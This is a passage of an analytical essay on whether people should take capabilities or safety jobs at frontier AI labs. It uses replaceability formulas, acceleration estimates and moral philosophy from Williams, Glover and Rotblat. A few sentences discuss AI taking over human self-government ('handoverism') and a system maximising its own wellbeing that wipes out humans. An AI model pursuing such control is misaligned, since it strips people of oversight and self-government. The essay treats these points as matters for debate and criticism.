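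In this example, both versions of the lab make the world safer, but the slower one reduces risk more. If leading added only one point of risk through acceleration, leading would be better and would reduce total risk by 3.4 points. If it added five, the world would be better off without the lab. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. METR's estimate covers how fast Anthropic improves its own models, but not how much its rivals speed up in response.

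Defenders of capabilities jobs often fail to distinguish the claim that Anthropic is good for the world from the claim that hiring another pretraining engineer there is good too. In the model, Anthropic can be good for the world even if an extra pretraining engineer makes the world worse, because that engineer raises *a* as well as *s*. Someone who believes that Anthropic is net positive still has to argue that it should be moving faster than it is, which is much harder when its chief executive thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

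Carlsmith points out that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some of its safety researchers would be at other labs, in government or at nonprofits, and he sees the concentration of so much talent in one company as a possible reason to think Anthropic does harm. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made it more cautious, faster or both.

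The assumption that rivals would carry on regardless is also in tension with the Race to the Top, which works only if rivals respond to what Anthropic does. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But if rivals copy its safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, they presumably also speed up when it releases a better model. If Anthropic counts their imitation as a benefit, it can't treat their speeding up as unavoidable.

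Carlsmith has a partial answer. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but he thinks some developers would keep going whatever the others did, so one lab shutting down wouldn't stop them. This is a fair reply to people who want Anthropic to close, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead, or that the developers who could be persuaded to slow down don't matter.

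### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Staff at other labs can make most of the same argument. They can also say that powerful AI is coming anyway, that they need frontier models for safety research, and that they can influence norms. Voicing concern publicly doesn't set Anthropic apart either. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. The labs differ in whether the world is safer when they get ahead of the others, which can't be true of all of them at once.

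For OpenAI, much depends on how far it accelerated the field. If Habryka is right that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, OpenAI has a lot of added risk to make up for. It would need strong evidence that it is more careful than its competitors, and both Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours view Anthropic more favourably. An OpenAI engineer could still argue that worried staff might do good inside the company, but that argument is about the engineer's influence, not the lab's merits.

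Google DeepMind relies less on the revenue argument, because Google can fund it from other businesses. Its staff can say that Google would build frontier models anyway, and that people with a long record of safety research should be the ones to do it. This is a reason to put safety-minded people in charge of the work, but a weaker reason to make Gemini more capable, since Google's money would keep DeepMind near the frontier even if it advanced more slowly.

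Carlsmith feels more comfortable working at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors. But he also thinks safety-focused people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. This raises the separate moral question of whether one may work for a harmful institution at all. Those people can't rely on his case for Anthropic and have to show that their own work does enough good to outweigh what they contribute to the lab.

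## How can the effect of one person's choice be estimated?

People who can't rely on the case for their lab have to estimate how much difference their own work makes. That depends on how much extra work the lab gets by hiring them, how much sooner powerful AI arrives as a result, and how much safety research would have been done in the lost time. Simple models can show how the estimate changes with each assumption, but their numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

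### How much extra work does the lab get?

Let *q* be the work a new employee would do, *n* the work the next-best candidate would have done, and *r* the chance that the lab would have filled the post with that candidate. By taking the job, the employee adds:

$$q - rn$$

Suppose the employee is 20% more productive than a typical researcher (*q* = 1.2), the runner-up is typical (*n* = 1.0), and the lab would have filled the post four times out of five (*r* = 0.8). The lab then gains 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.4 of a researcher, a third of what the employee appears to contribute. Other assumptions give very different answers:

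| Situation | *q* | *n* | *r* | Work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lab would certainly have hired the runner-up | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Lab would probably have left the post empty | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Runner-up is much weaker | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Runner-up is slightly better | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the employee slows the lab down by taking the job, though few applicants would give that as their reason.

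In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically negligible because someone else would do the job otherwise, and it used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful work. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which points out that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". 80,000 Hours now advises people to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

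The formula also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If they leave AI, the industry gains 0.4 of a researcher, as before. If they take a post at a rival lab that would otherwise have stayed empty, they do their 1.0 of work there. Since this happens 80% of the time, the industry gains 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and replaceability no longer reduces the estimate. The second case is more realistic when labs compete for the same few people. If the runner-up goes into safety research instead, the employee can claim some credit for that.

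The same formula applies to safety jobs. So many people want them that *r* is probably close to one. If *q* = 1.2 and *n* = 1.0, safety research loses only 0.2 of a researcher when someone turns down a safety job.

### How much sooner does powerful AI arrive?

Labs combine researchers with computing power, so 1% more researchers doesn't mean 1% more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the effect from spending. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, increasing an input by 1% increases research by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the cost. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

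If a lab with 1,000 researchers gains one more for a year, its workforce grows by 0.1% and its research effort by about 0.033%. If progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, the lab ends the year about three hours ahead of where it would have been. For the 0.4 of a researcher in the earlier example, the gain is a little over an hour. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the effect of labour much higher, at 0.8% more research output for each 1% more labour, which would raise the three-hour gain to seven hours.

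These figures are close to the hour and a half that one of 80,000 Hours' experts calculated, but both calculations treat every researcher as average. An engineer who contributes ten times the average would save the lab thirty hours. The cost share also reflects how much managers believe researchers contribute, and the managers may be wrong.

Evidence suggests that extra people add very little without extra computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. Nick Joseph, by contrast, thought people and time were the limit at Anthropic.

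The statistics can support either view, depending on how computing power is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labs can substitute researchers for computing power, on a scale where zero means that extra researchers add nothing without a matching increase in computing power. When the study measures total research computing power, the estimate is 2.58, which means researchers are a good substitute. When it measures how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, the estimate is −0.10, effectively zero. In the second case, a new pretraining engineer would mostly compete with colleagues for the same chips.

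Work that speeds up AI research by hours today may also bring powerful AI forward by only minutes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI progress as depending on all the research done so far, after allowing for duplicated effort. In a model like this, one person adds a fixed amount of research, which a larger field would produce in less time. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, three hours saved today would bring powerful AI forward by only about 20 minutes if it arrives two years from now. The harm would shrink by less than a factor of nine if safety research is also growing, because more safety work would be done in those 20 minutes than in 20 minutes today.

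Paul Christiano's guesses about investment imply that extra effort has diminishing returns. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that raising total AI investment by 2–5% for one year would bring powerful AI less than a week closer. If progress were strictly proportional to investment, the same increase would bring it 7 to 18 days closer.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture says it is dangerous to argue that a small speedup doesn't matter if others would soon have done the same work. The effect depends on how soon they would have done it and how many people use the result. If an engineer finds a technique a month early and it spreads, the whole field gets an extra month's use of it.

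### What does an extra person add when AI does most of the coding?

Tadepalli's model suggests that one more person may still make a difference, even though AI now writes most of the code at leading labs. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and progress on one task can't fully make up for a lack of progress on another. As AI takes over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and those tasks become the bottleneck.

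The table below applies Tadepalli's formula to a lab of 1,000 people, with invented figures for how much AI can do. Unlike the earlier calculation, it ignores the cost of running experiments.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour for each human researcher | Research one extra person adds (no AI = 1) | Time saved by a year of their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 10 researchers' worth | 3.5 | 7.1 hours |
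| 90% | 10 researchers' worth | 1.2 | 0.9 hours |
| 90% | 100 researchers' worth | 23 | 3.0 hours |

An extra person can therefore produce far more research than before yet change the date by less, because everyone else is also working faster. The effect is smallest when AI can do nearly everything but the lab can't run much of it. Few tasks then require a person, so adding one helps little more than running another copy of the AI.

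No lab has published enough to show which row is closest to reality. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around four times in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview and around two times in METR's own survey. It notes that both sources include cautions about these figures. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, which METR considers difficult to translate into research productivity. None of these figures is an estimate of what one more employee would add.

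### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

People who defend training programmes often compare the sizes of the two fields. One gives a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so the programme seems to have helped even though half its graduates went into capabilities. MATS's record is far better than this even split, at about eight safety roles for each capabilities role.

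The ratio matters if safety research has to be done before a deadline that capabilities work brings nearer. Suppose powerful AI requires 100,000 person-years of capabilities research. The 10,000 capabilities researchers will finish in ten years, and by then the 1,000 safety researchers will have done 10,000 person-years of work. One more safety researcher adds ten person-years to that total. One more capabilities researcher brings the deadline forward by about a thousandth of a year, so the 1,000 safety researchers lose about one person-year of work between them. One safety researcher therefore offsets ten capabilities researchers, which is also the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. The programme with 500 graduates in each field shortens the deadline to about 9.5 years but raises total safety research to about 14,300 person-years.

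This calculation assumes that 1% more safety researchers make 1% more progress on safety, and that 1% more capabilities researchers shorten the wait by 1%. Let *p* and *k* stand for the true percentages, *S* for the number of safety researchers and *C* for the number of capabilities researchers. If safety progress is otherwise proportional to the time available, one safety researcher offsets this many capabilities researchers:

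$$\frac{p}{k} \times \frac{C}{S}$$

| Extra safety progress from 1% more safety researchers (*p*) | Time lost to 1% more capabilities researchers (*k*) | Capabilities researchers offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.33% | 30 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3% | 1% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

The published guesses fall in the upper part of this range. In 2023 Kidd judged that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. The commenter who gave MATS's eight-to-one figure later put the break-even point closer to one safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, though they didn't think 1 to 10 was crazy. They gave no calculation. A ratio of 1 to 100 would make sense if computing power is the main limit on progress, so that extra capabilities staff hardly matter, or if the capabilities field is much more than ten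 times the size of the safety field.

Kidd's reasons were that safety still had many easy discoveries left and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The second reason doesn't apply to engineers on a frontier lab's pretraining team, and some MATS alumni have joined such teams. If one of these engineers speeds up the arrival of powerful AI as much as ten typical capabilities researchers do, a break-even point of 1 to 10 becomes 1 to 1.

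These ratios also show how much good a capabilities employee has to do on the side to offset the harm of their job. At 1 to 10, a typical engineer would need to produce a tenth of a safety researcher's output, perhaps by spending half a day a week on useful safety work or by paying someone else to do it. At 1 to 1, they would need to produce as much as a full-time safety researcher, so they could just as well take a safety job.

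### When safety research needs time more than people

Extra safety researchers can't help much if the work has to happen in sequence. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, gives an extreme example. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years, and researchers can do 900 of these in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that can run at the same time but each take 25 years, however many people join them. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish these projects, and adding safety researchers can't make up for it.

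The same thing could happen in the example of the training programme, which shortened the deadline from ten years to about 9.5. If the longest chain of safety work takes 9.8 years, researchers would finish in time without the programme but miss the deadline with it, even though the programme improves the ratio and increases the total amount of safety research by 43%.

Few commenters on the post fully accepted this picture. One pointed out that its examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can split up their work, as rapid wartime technological progress shows. Another answered that this applies only once a field knows roughly what it is trying to build, and that alignment researchers don't know this. The disagreement is partly about what kind of solution would be good enough. People who expect alignment to come from steadily testing and repairing real models will think extra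 people help a great deal, while those who think it requires a new theory of minds will worry more about lost years.

A third commenter asked whether capabilities research has bottlenecks of its own. If the slowest part is a sequence of discoveries that extra staff can't speed up, most engineers don't bring the deadline closer. But if labs already know the basic recipe and mainly have to scale it up, extra engineers could bring the deadline closer without speeding up the slow parts of safety research.

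### Safety work that also speeds up capabilities

The calculation so far assumes that safety researchers have no effect on capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers, a dual-use project does net harm only when each person on it speeds up AI as much as ten capabilities researchers would. That threshold is high, but a few projects might exceed it. Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, which suggests an effect much larger than that of ten average researchers. If one safety researcher offsets only one capabilities researcher, even an ordinary dual-use project could do net harm.

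*Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that people should compare a project's effects on safety and capabilities instead of labelling it as one or the other. It describes the criticism of RLHF as a complaint that RLHF accelerated AI too much for the amount of alignment it provided. In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain proposed a much stricter version of this test in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They compare the research still needed to build safe AI with the research still needed to build AI of any kind. In their example, safe AI needs 2,000 more units of safety research and unsafe AI needs only 200 more units of capabilities research, so a project must produce at least ten units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research it leaks. One of their imaginary projects, a simulation of a rat, fails because it produces only six units of safety research per unit leaked.

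The rat simulation would easily pass the earlier test, since it produces far more safety research than capabilities research. The two tests give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what everyone else will do. If the rest of the world keeps producing ten units of capabilities research for every unit of safety research, using up one unit of the remaining capabilities research removes a tenth of a unit of safety research, and the simulation adds 5.9 units of safety research overall. If the rest of the world later produces ten units of safety research for every unit of capabilities research, using up that unit removes ten units of safety research, and the simulation reduces the total by four.

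This is a serious problem for the ratio argument. At today's ratio, Gooen and Shovelain's imaginary world would fail by a huge margin with or without the rat simulation. The project is most likely to decide the outcome if many other people later move into safety and narrowly succeed or fail. In that case, the time it used up was very valuable. Anyone who expects governments or labs to take safety much more seriously should therefore be more reluctant to speed up AI now than the current ratio suggests. This objection is weaker for people who think extra safety research lowers the risk gradually, with no fixed amount that must be finished.

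A more recent defence, *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, argues that the side effects of such work are small relative to its benefits, and that current models are aligned enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them more helpful with alignment research. However, if a better model makes all safety and capabilities researchers 1% more productive, the two effects cancel out in the simple race, and safety loses whenever it depends on calendar time. The defence works only if the improvement helps alignment research considerably more than capabilities research.

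### What nobody has measured

Labs could supply some of the missing numbers. Their recruiters know how often a post stays empty after someone declines it, and how highly interviewers rated the runner-up, but no lab has published either figure. Outsiders also don't know how much of the research each person contributes, or how much an advance at one lab speeds up its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on running AI for their own research, and say that existing estimates of how well researchers substitute for computing power are inconclusive.

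An experiment would be expensive, because a lab would have to give teams random numbers of researchers and random amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If a manager expected 26% more progress from twice the researchers, that would imply that 1% more researchers add about a third of a percent to progress, the same as the estimate from pay.

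The safety side of the calculation is less well measured. Gooen and Shovelain left their inputs for others to estimate, and no one has yet measured how much a typical safety project advances capabilities or how much safety research has to happen in sequence. Labs could also ask the heads of their safety teams Cunningham and colleagues' question. If most of them said that doubling their staff would barely speed up their work, one safety researcher would offset far fewer capabilities researchers than Kidd supposed.

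## Is it wrong to do dangerous work in order to reduce the danger?

Knowing exactly how much one engineer raises or lowers the risk wouldn't settle whether the engineer may take the job. This is because under some moral theories, only an act's results matter, while under others, people shouldn't take part in certain projects even if taking part would make the results somewhat better. Philosophers were debating this about weapons research long before anyone applied it to AI labs.

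### George the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named George who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone with no scruples who will push the research faster than George would. He is making the offer partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

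Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, George should accept. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was right, and he objected to a theory under which it is obvious.

Williams had two objections, which *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, treats separately. The first is that under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George would have to answer for his rival's research as well as his own. The second, which Williams stressed more, is about integrity, by which he meant the connection between people's actions and the convictions they have built their lives around. If George must give up his opposition whenever someone else's plans change which action has the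 best consequences, other people's projects determine what he does. In much of his work, Williams tried to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*.

A utilitarian could defend George's refusal by pointing to the indirect effects of taking the job, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* calls "remote effects". George might feel terrible in the job, and other chemists might follow his example. Williams thought neither point would help much. If taking the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational, and his example will influence only people who hear about it and think their own situation is similar. This influence is probably larger at AI labs, because newcomers notice where well-known safety researchers work.

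The main reply to Williams is that the people whom the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does. If his refusal puts them in more danger, he may seem to care too much about his moral purity. Williams answered this charge in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. He argued that someone who refuses because the weapons are abhorrent is thinking about the weapons and needn't be thinking about his own virtue. This is a good defence of George's motives, but his refusal may still put other people in more danger.

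In AI, Williams's objection applies most strongly to an engineer who thinks nobody should be building frontier models and would have to act against that conviction every day. It applies much less to one whose deepest commitment is to prevent a catastrophe and who sees a lab job as the best way to do it.

George does good by slowing the research down, because he is less zealous than his rival, but a safety-motivated engineer who hopes to influence a lab has to do the capabilities work well. The older chemist's argument would therefore apply better to a half-hearted pretraining engineer than to an excellent one.

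### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined arguments like the older chemist's in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a single person's contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that somebody else would do the same thing anyway.

Glover answers the first excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then begin to worry about the harm, so next time each takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so every bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who does one has caused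 a hundredth of it.

By the same reasoning, even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction can matter a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, an engineer who raises or lowers that risk by one in a billion causes or prevents eight deaths on average. So having only a small effect doesn't excuse taking a job that increases the risk, or make a job that reduces it pointless.

Glover took the second excuse more seriously. If someone else would do the same work with the same results, refusing does no direct good. But he thought people who use this excuse often overlook side effects, especially on other people's behaviour. Refusing can make the next refusal easier, while accepting can make the work seem more normal. He also considered the opposing view that a person should refuse to take part in evil even if it happens anyway. He named it after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who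 said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover worried that this view, too, can become a preoccupation with one's own virtue.

The replaceability argument is least convincing when everyone involved can make it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that both act wrongly because together they kill him. Similarly, staff at each of three labs could be right that the other two would build dangerous AI without them, even though it would not exist if all three refused.

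The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that developers keep going partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and that they generally don't believe anyone could stop the race. He considered that belief mistaken, because governments could restrict access to the enormous numbers of chips the work requires. If he is right, whether a rival would do the work anyway depends partly on policy, which the labs can influence.

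This doesn't make one junior engineer's refusal any more effective. Being replaceable can still reduce the harm a particular person does, as the calculations of extra work showed. It is a much weaker excuse for a chief executive or lead researcher, whose decisions other labs watch and who could help arrange for everyone to stop.

### Degrees of complicity

People can also share the blame for a wrong they didn't commit. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin analysed this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora had worked as a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and one of their main examples is the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide. Aid workers there kept refugees alive, but some of the aid supported the killers who controlled the camps.

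Lepora and Goodin first distinguish joint wrongdoers, who carry out a wrong together, from accomplices, who only contribute to somebody else's wrong. An accomplice can collaborate by helping with a plan that others made, connive by deliberately ignoring it, or condone it by treating it as acceptable. Simply being near a wrong does not make a person complicit.

How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on several things:

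- how bad the wrong is
- whether the person acted freely, and knew (or should have known) that they were contributing to a wrong
- how essential and how direct their contribution was
- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose

On this account, complicity always counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. An aid worker might be right to stay in the camp and still be complicit.

None of this applies unless there is a wrong to be complicit in. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a lab does wrong by building a frontier model that carries a serious risk of killing everyone. Someone who thinks the lab makes the world safer may deny this. For anyone who accepts it, three jobs at the same lab come out quite differently:

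| Job | Contribution to the danger | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Direct: helps to create the dangerous model | Finding a technique that nobody else would have found soon |
| Safety researcher | Indirect: may help the lab to release the model or to look responsible | Keeping quiet about tests they know are inadequate |
| Recruiter | Through other people: finds the staff who build the model | Persuading worried applicants with claims the recruiter doubts |

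The pretraining researcher may be a joint wrongdoer rather than an accomplice, since training the model is what creates the danger. Privately wishing the lab were more careful doesn't change that, although it does mean that the researcher doesn't fully share the lab's purpose. A safety-motivated researcher is also more blameworthy under Lepora and Goodin's criteria than a colleague who does the same work but sincerely thinks the danger is nonsense, because the safety-motivated researcher understands the danger better. The exception is when the colleague should have known better. The safety-motivated researcher therefore needs a correspondingly strong reason for doing the work.

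Safety researchers vary more in how much they contribute to a product launch. One who deliberately trains faulty models to study how faults arise contributes very little. One whose tests clear a model for release is much closer to the decision, and might be tacitly going along with wrongdoing if they let managers treat weak evidence as proof of safety. A safety researcher's reputation can also make a lab look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith worried about this when he joined Anthropic, and wrote his essay partly so that people would not take his choice as approval of everything the company does.

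How directly someone works on a model is, by itself, a poor measure of their complicity. A recruiter who fills twenty posts that would otherwise have stayed empty could speed up the lab more than any one of the people hired, even though the recruiter never works on a model and each hire freely chooses to take the job.

### May one work for a harmful institution?

In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job...?*, which covers harmful careers in general, 80,000 Hours argues that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. It says people who think they have found an exception have usually overlooked a harmless job that would do as much good. It also thinks people should give some weight to the possibility that causing serious harm is wrong whatever the benefits, though it doesn't rule out harmful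 jobs entirely.

Its advice about frontier labs, which allows for work that reduces risk by more than it adds, is in slight tension with this, because the general advice is to distrust weighing benefits against harms. The two can reasonably be reconciled by considering who is harmed and who benefits. A tobacco executive who gives a large salary to charity harms smokers in order to help other people, whereas an engineer who makes a catastrophe slightly more likely in one way and much less likely in another affects the same people both times and leaves them safer overall. Someone who takes a capabilities job mainly to donate the pay to unrelated causes can't use that defence.

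Carlsmith goes further than 80,000 Hours in defending people who work at harmful institutions. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but writes that this is "not, for me, a decisive crux", because what matters is whether his own work there would be good. He still starts from a presumption against jobs at harmful institutions, because new employees should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, and so to do harm. He thinks particular work can be an exception, but that people have to examine each case and allow for their own bias.

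Carlsmith then asks whether a job that does good on balance could still be wrong to take, either because it breaks a moral rule or because taking it would be a bad policy for everyone in a similar position to follow. He doesn't try to settle the question. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work at AI companies, and he acknowledges that his conclusion depends on whether that intuition is reliable.

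Intuitions about people we like and respect are weak evidence. Hubinger and Perez are also known for safety research, which can plausibly counteract a lab's harmful work. A pretraining engineer strengthens the lab's main activity, so Carlsmith's starting assumption counts much more heavily against that job. He shows that "the lab is harmful" isn't a complete argument against working there, but the engineer still has to make the case for taking the job.

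### People who never agreed to the risk

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Unlike a test pilot, who agrees to the danger and gets paid for it, almost nobody whom a frontier model might kill has agreed to the risk. Carlsmith largely shares this objection. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company may do so.

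But consent can't be an absolute requirement. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a rule that everyone must agree to every risk would forbid driving, aviation and most of medicine. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it's part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving more or less passes, because pedestrians also travel by car and receive deliveries, the same traffic laws bind everyone, and insurers compensate people who are hurt.

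Frontier AI does much worse on this test. Many people might gain from new medicines and cheaper services, but investors and employees will gain far more, and nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. Building it without delay may not even be in people's self-interest. Carlsmith thinks that someone who cared only about surviving and enjoying the benefits would probably still want to delay superintelligence for at least a few years while safety research caught up.

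Safety-motivated staff would reply that they didn't create the danger and that the people at risk would surely welcome someone who reduces it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient for much the same reason. This argument is persuasive for work that clearly lowers everyone's risk, but weaker for capabilities work, whose benefit depends on a disputed theory about which lab ought to be ahead. Unlike the unconscious patient, the public can also hear the argument and reject it, and some people might prefer a ban to a more careful competitor. Anyone who relies on what the public would agree to therefore has good reason to support laws that let the public decide, as Carlsmith does.

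The same objection applies to what labs would do if everything went well, because reducing the risk of extinction doesn't by itself entitle anyone to choose what replaces human self-government. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man building AI at a big lab who expects a benevolent AI to end up ruling over people permanently. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but it was much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want this but have no better plan. Dario Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handing over control, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing suggests otherwise.

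### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* that the moral theory behind much of this reasoning is dangerous. He claims that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings and gives humans no special priority. If AI systems could experience far more pleasure than people, the theory could imply that they should receive nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a compromise that gives such beings 99.99% of resources and leaves humans the rest.

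He concedes perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. But he fears they would accept some risk of it for a vastly happier future, or release an AI with utilitarian values if voters chose to keep humans in charge. He calls utilitarian influence at the labs an "insider threat", and suggests the US government could block it once AI development depends less on individual talent.

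There is little evidence that many lab employees think this way. Hendrycks relies partly on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also lists friendships and marriages that link Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Connor Williams cites Teslo's higher estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, but a person can support that without being a utilitarian or wanting anyone to die.

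Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems may have no wellbeing, or may suffer. That reader also objected that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, when slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another argued that even someone who wanted happy AI systems to replace humanity would have to solve alignment first, since a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of wellbeing. A third was less sure, because a system told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humans in the process.

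Hendrycks's alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to oneself. This fits how parents feel about their children, but *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique published before his essay, finds that his illustrative figures make a person matter to themselves about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger does. That is a serious problem for Eigenism, though it doesn't rescue utilitarianism. Most people's moral views lie between the two.

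The essay has less to do with capabilities jobs than its language suggests. It criticises impartiality between humans and machines, but George's problem arises even if only humans count. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still join a lab to make their deaths less likely. A stronger reason for concern is that any theory that lets people trade a chance of catastrophe against large benefits relies heavily on their private estimates of both, which may be badly wrong. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a different complaint, that the movement has grown too close to the companies. That concern is about judgement and would apply to people with any moral theory.

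### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, faced a real version of George's choice. He thought scientists shouldn't build weapons, but he feared that Germany would develop an atomic bomb, and he decided that the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

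Rotblat's case resembles that of a safety-motivated engineer. He did dangerous work because he thought a worse group might otherwise get there first, and he later came to doubt this argument because the bomb might not have deterred Hitler. The project continued without him and tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. He still had influence over nuclear weapons work after leaving. He moved into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

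In other ways the comparison fails. Rotblat's reason depended on one enemy's programme, and a single piece of news removed it. A lab today has several rivals, and no report is likely to show that they have all given up. The bomb's makers also meant it to be able to kill, whereas AI developers hope to prevent the disaster they fear and expect their systems to do a great deal of good. Their intentions are better, but the risk they impose is not necessarily lower. Physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and judged it practically impossible, while Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is above 10%.

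Rotblat was also far less free to explain himself than AI researchers who resign, who can usually give their reasons in public. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why others had stayed after the German threat disappeared. Most commonly, they were curious whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could come later. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Few of them had come to Los Alamos for these reasons, so people who take a dangerous job need to check whether their original justification still holds after they start. An engineer who joins a lab to stop a less careful rival from winning should be able to say in advance what would end that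 justification, such as the lab gaining a clear lead and refusing to use it to slow down.

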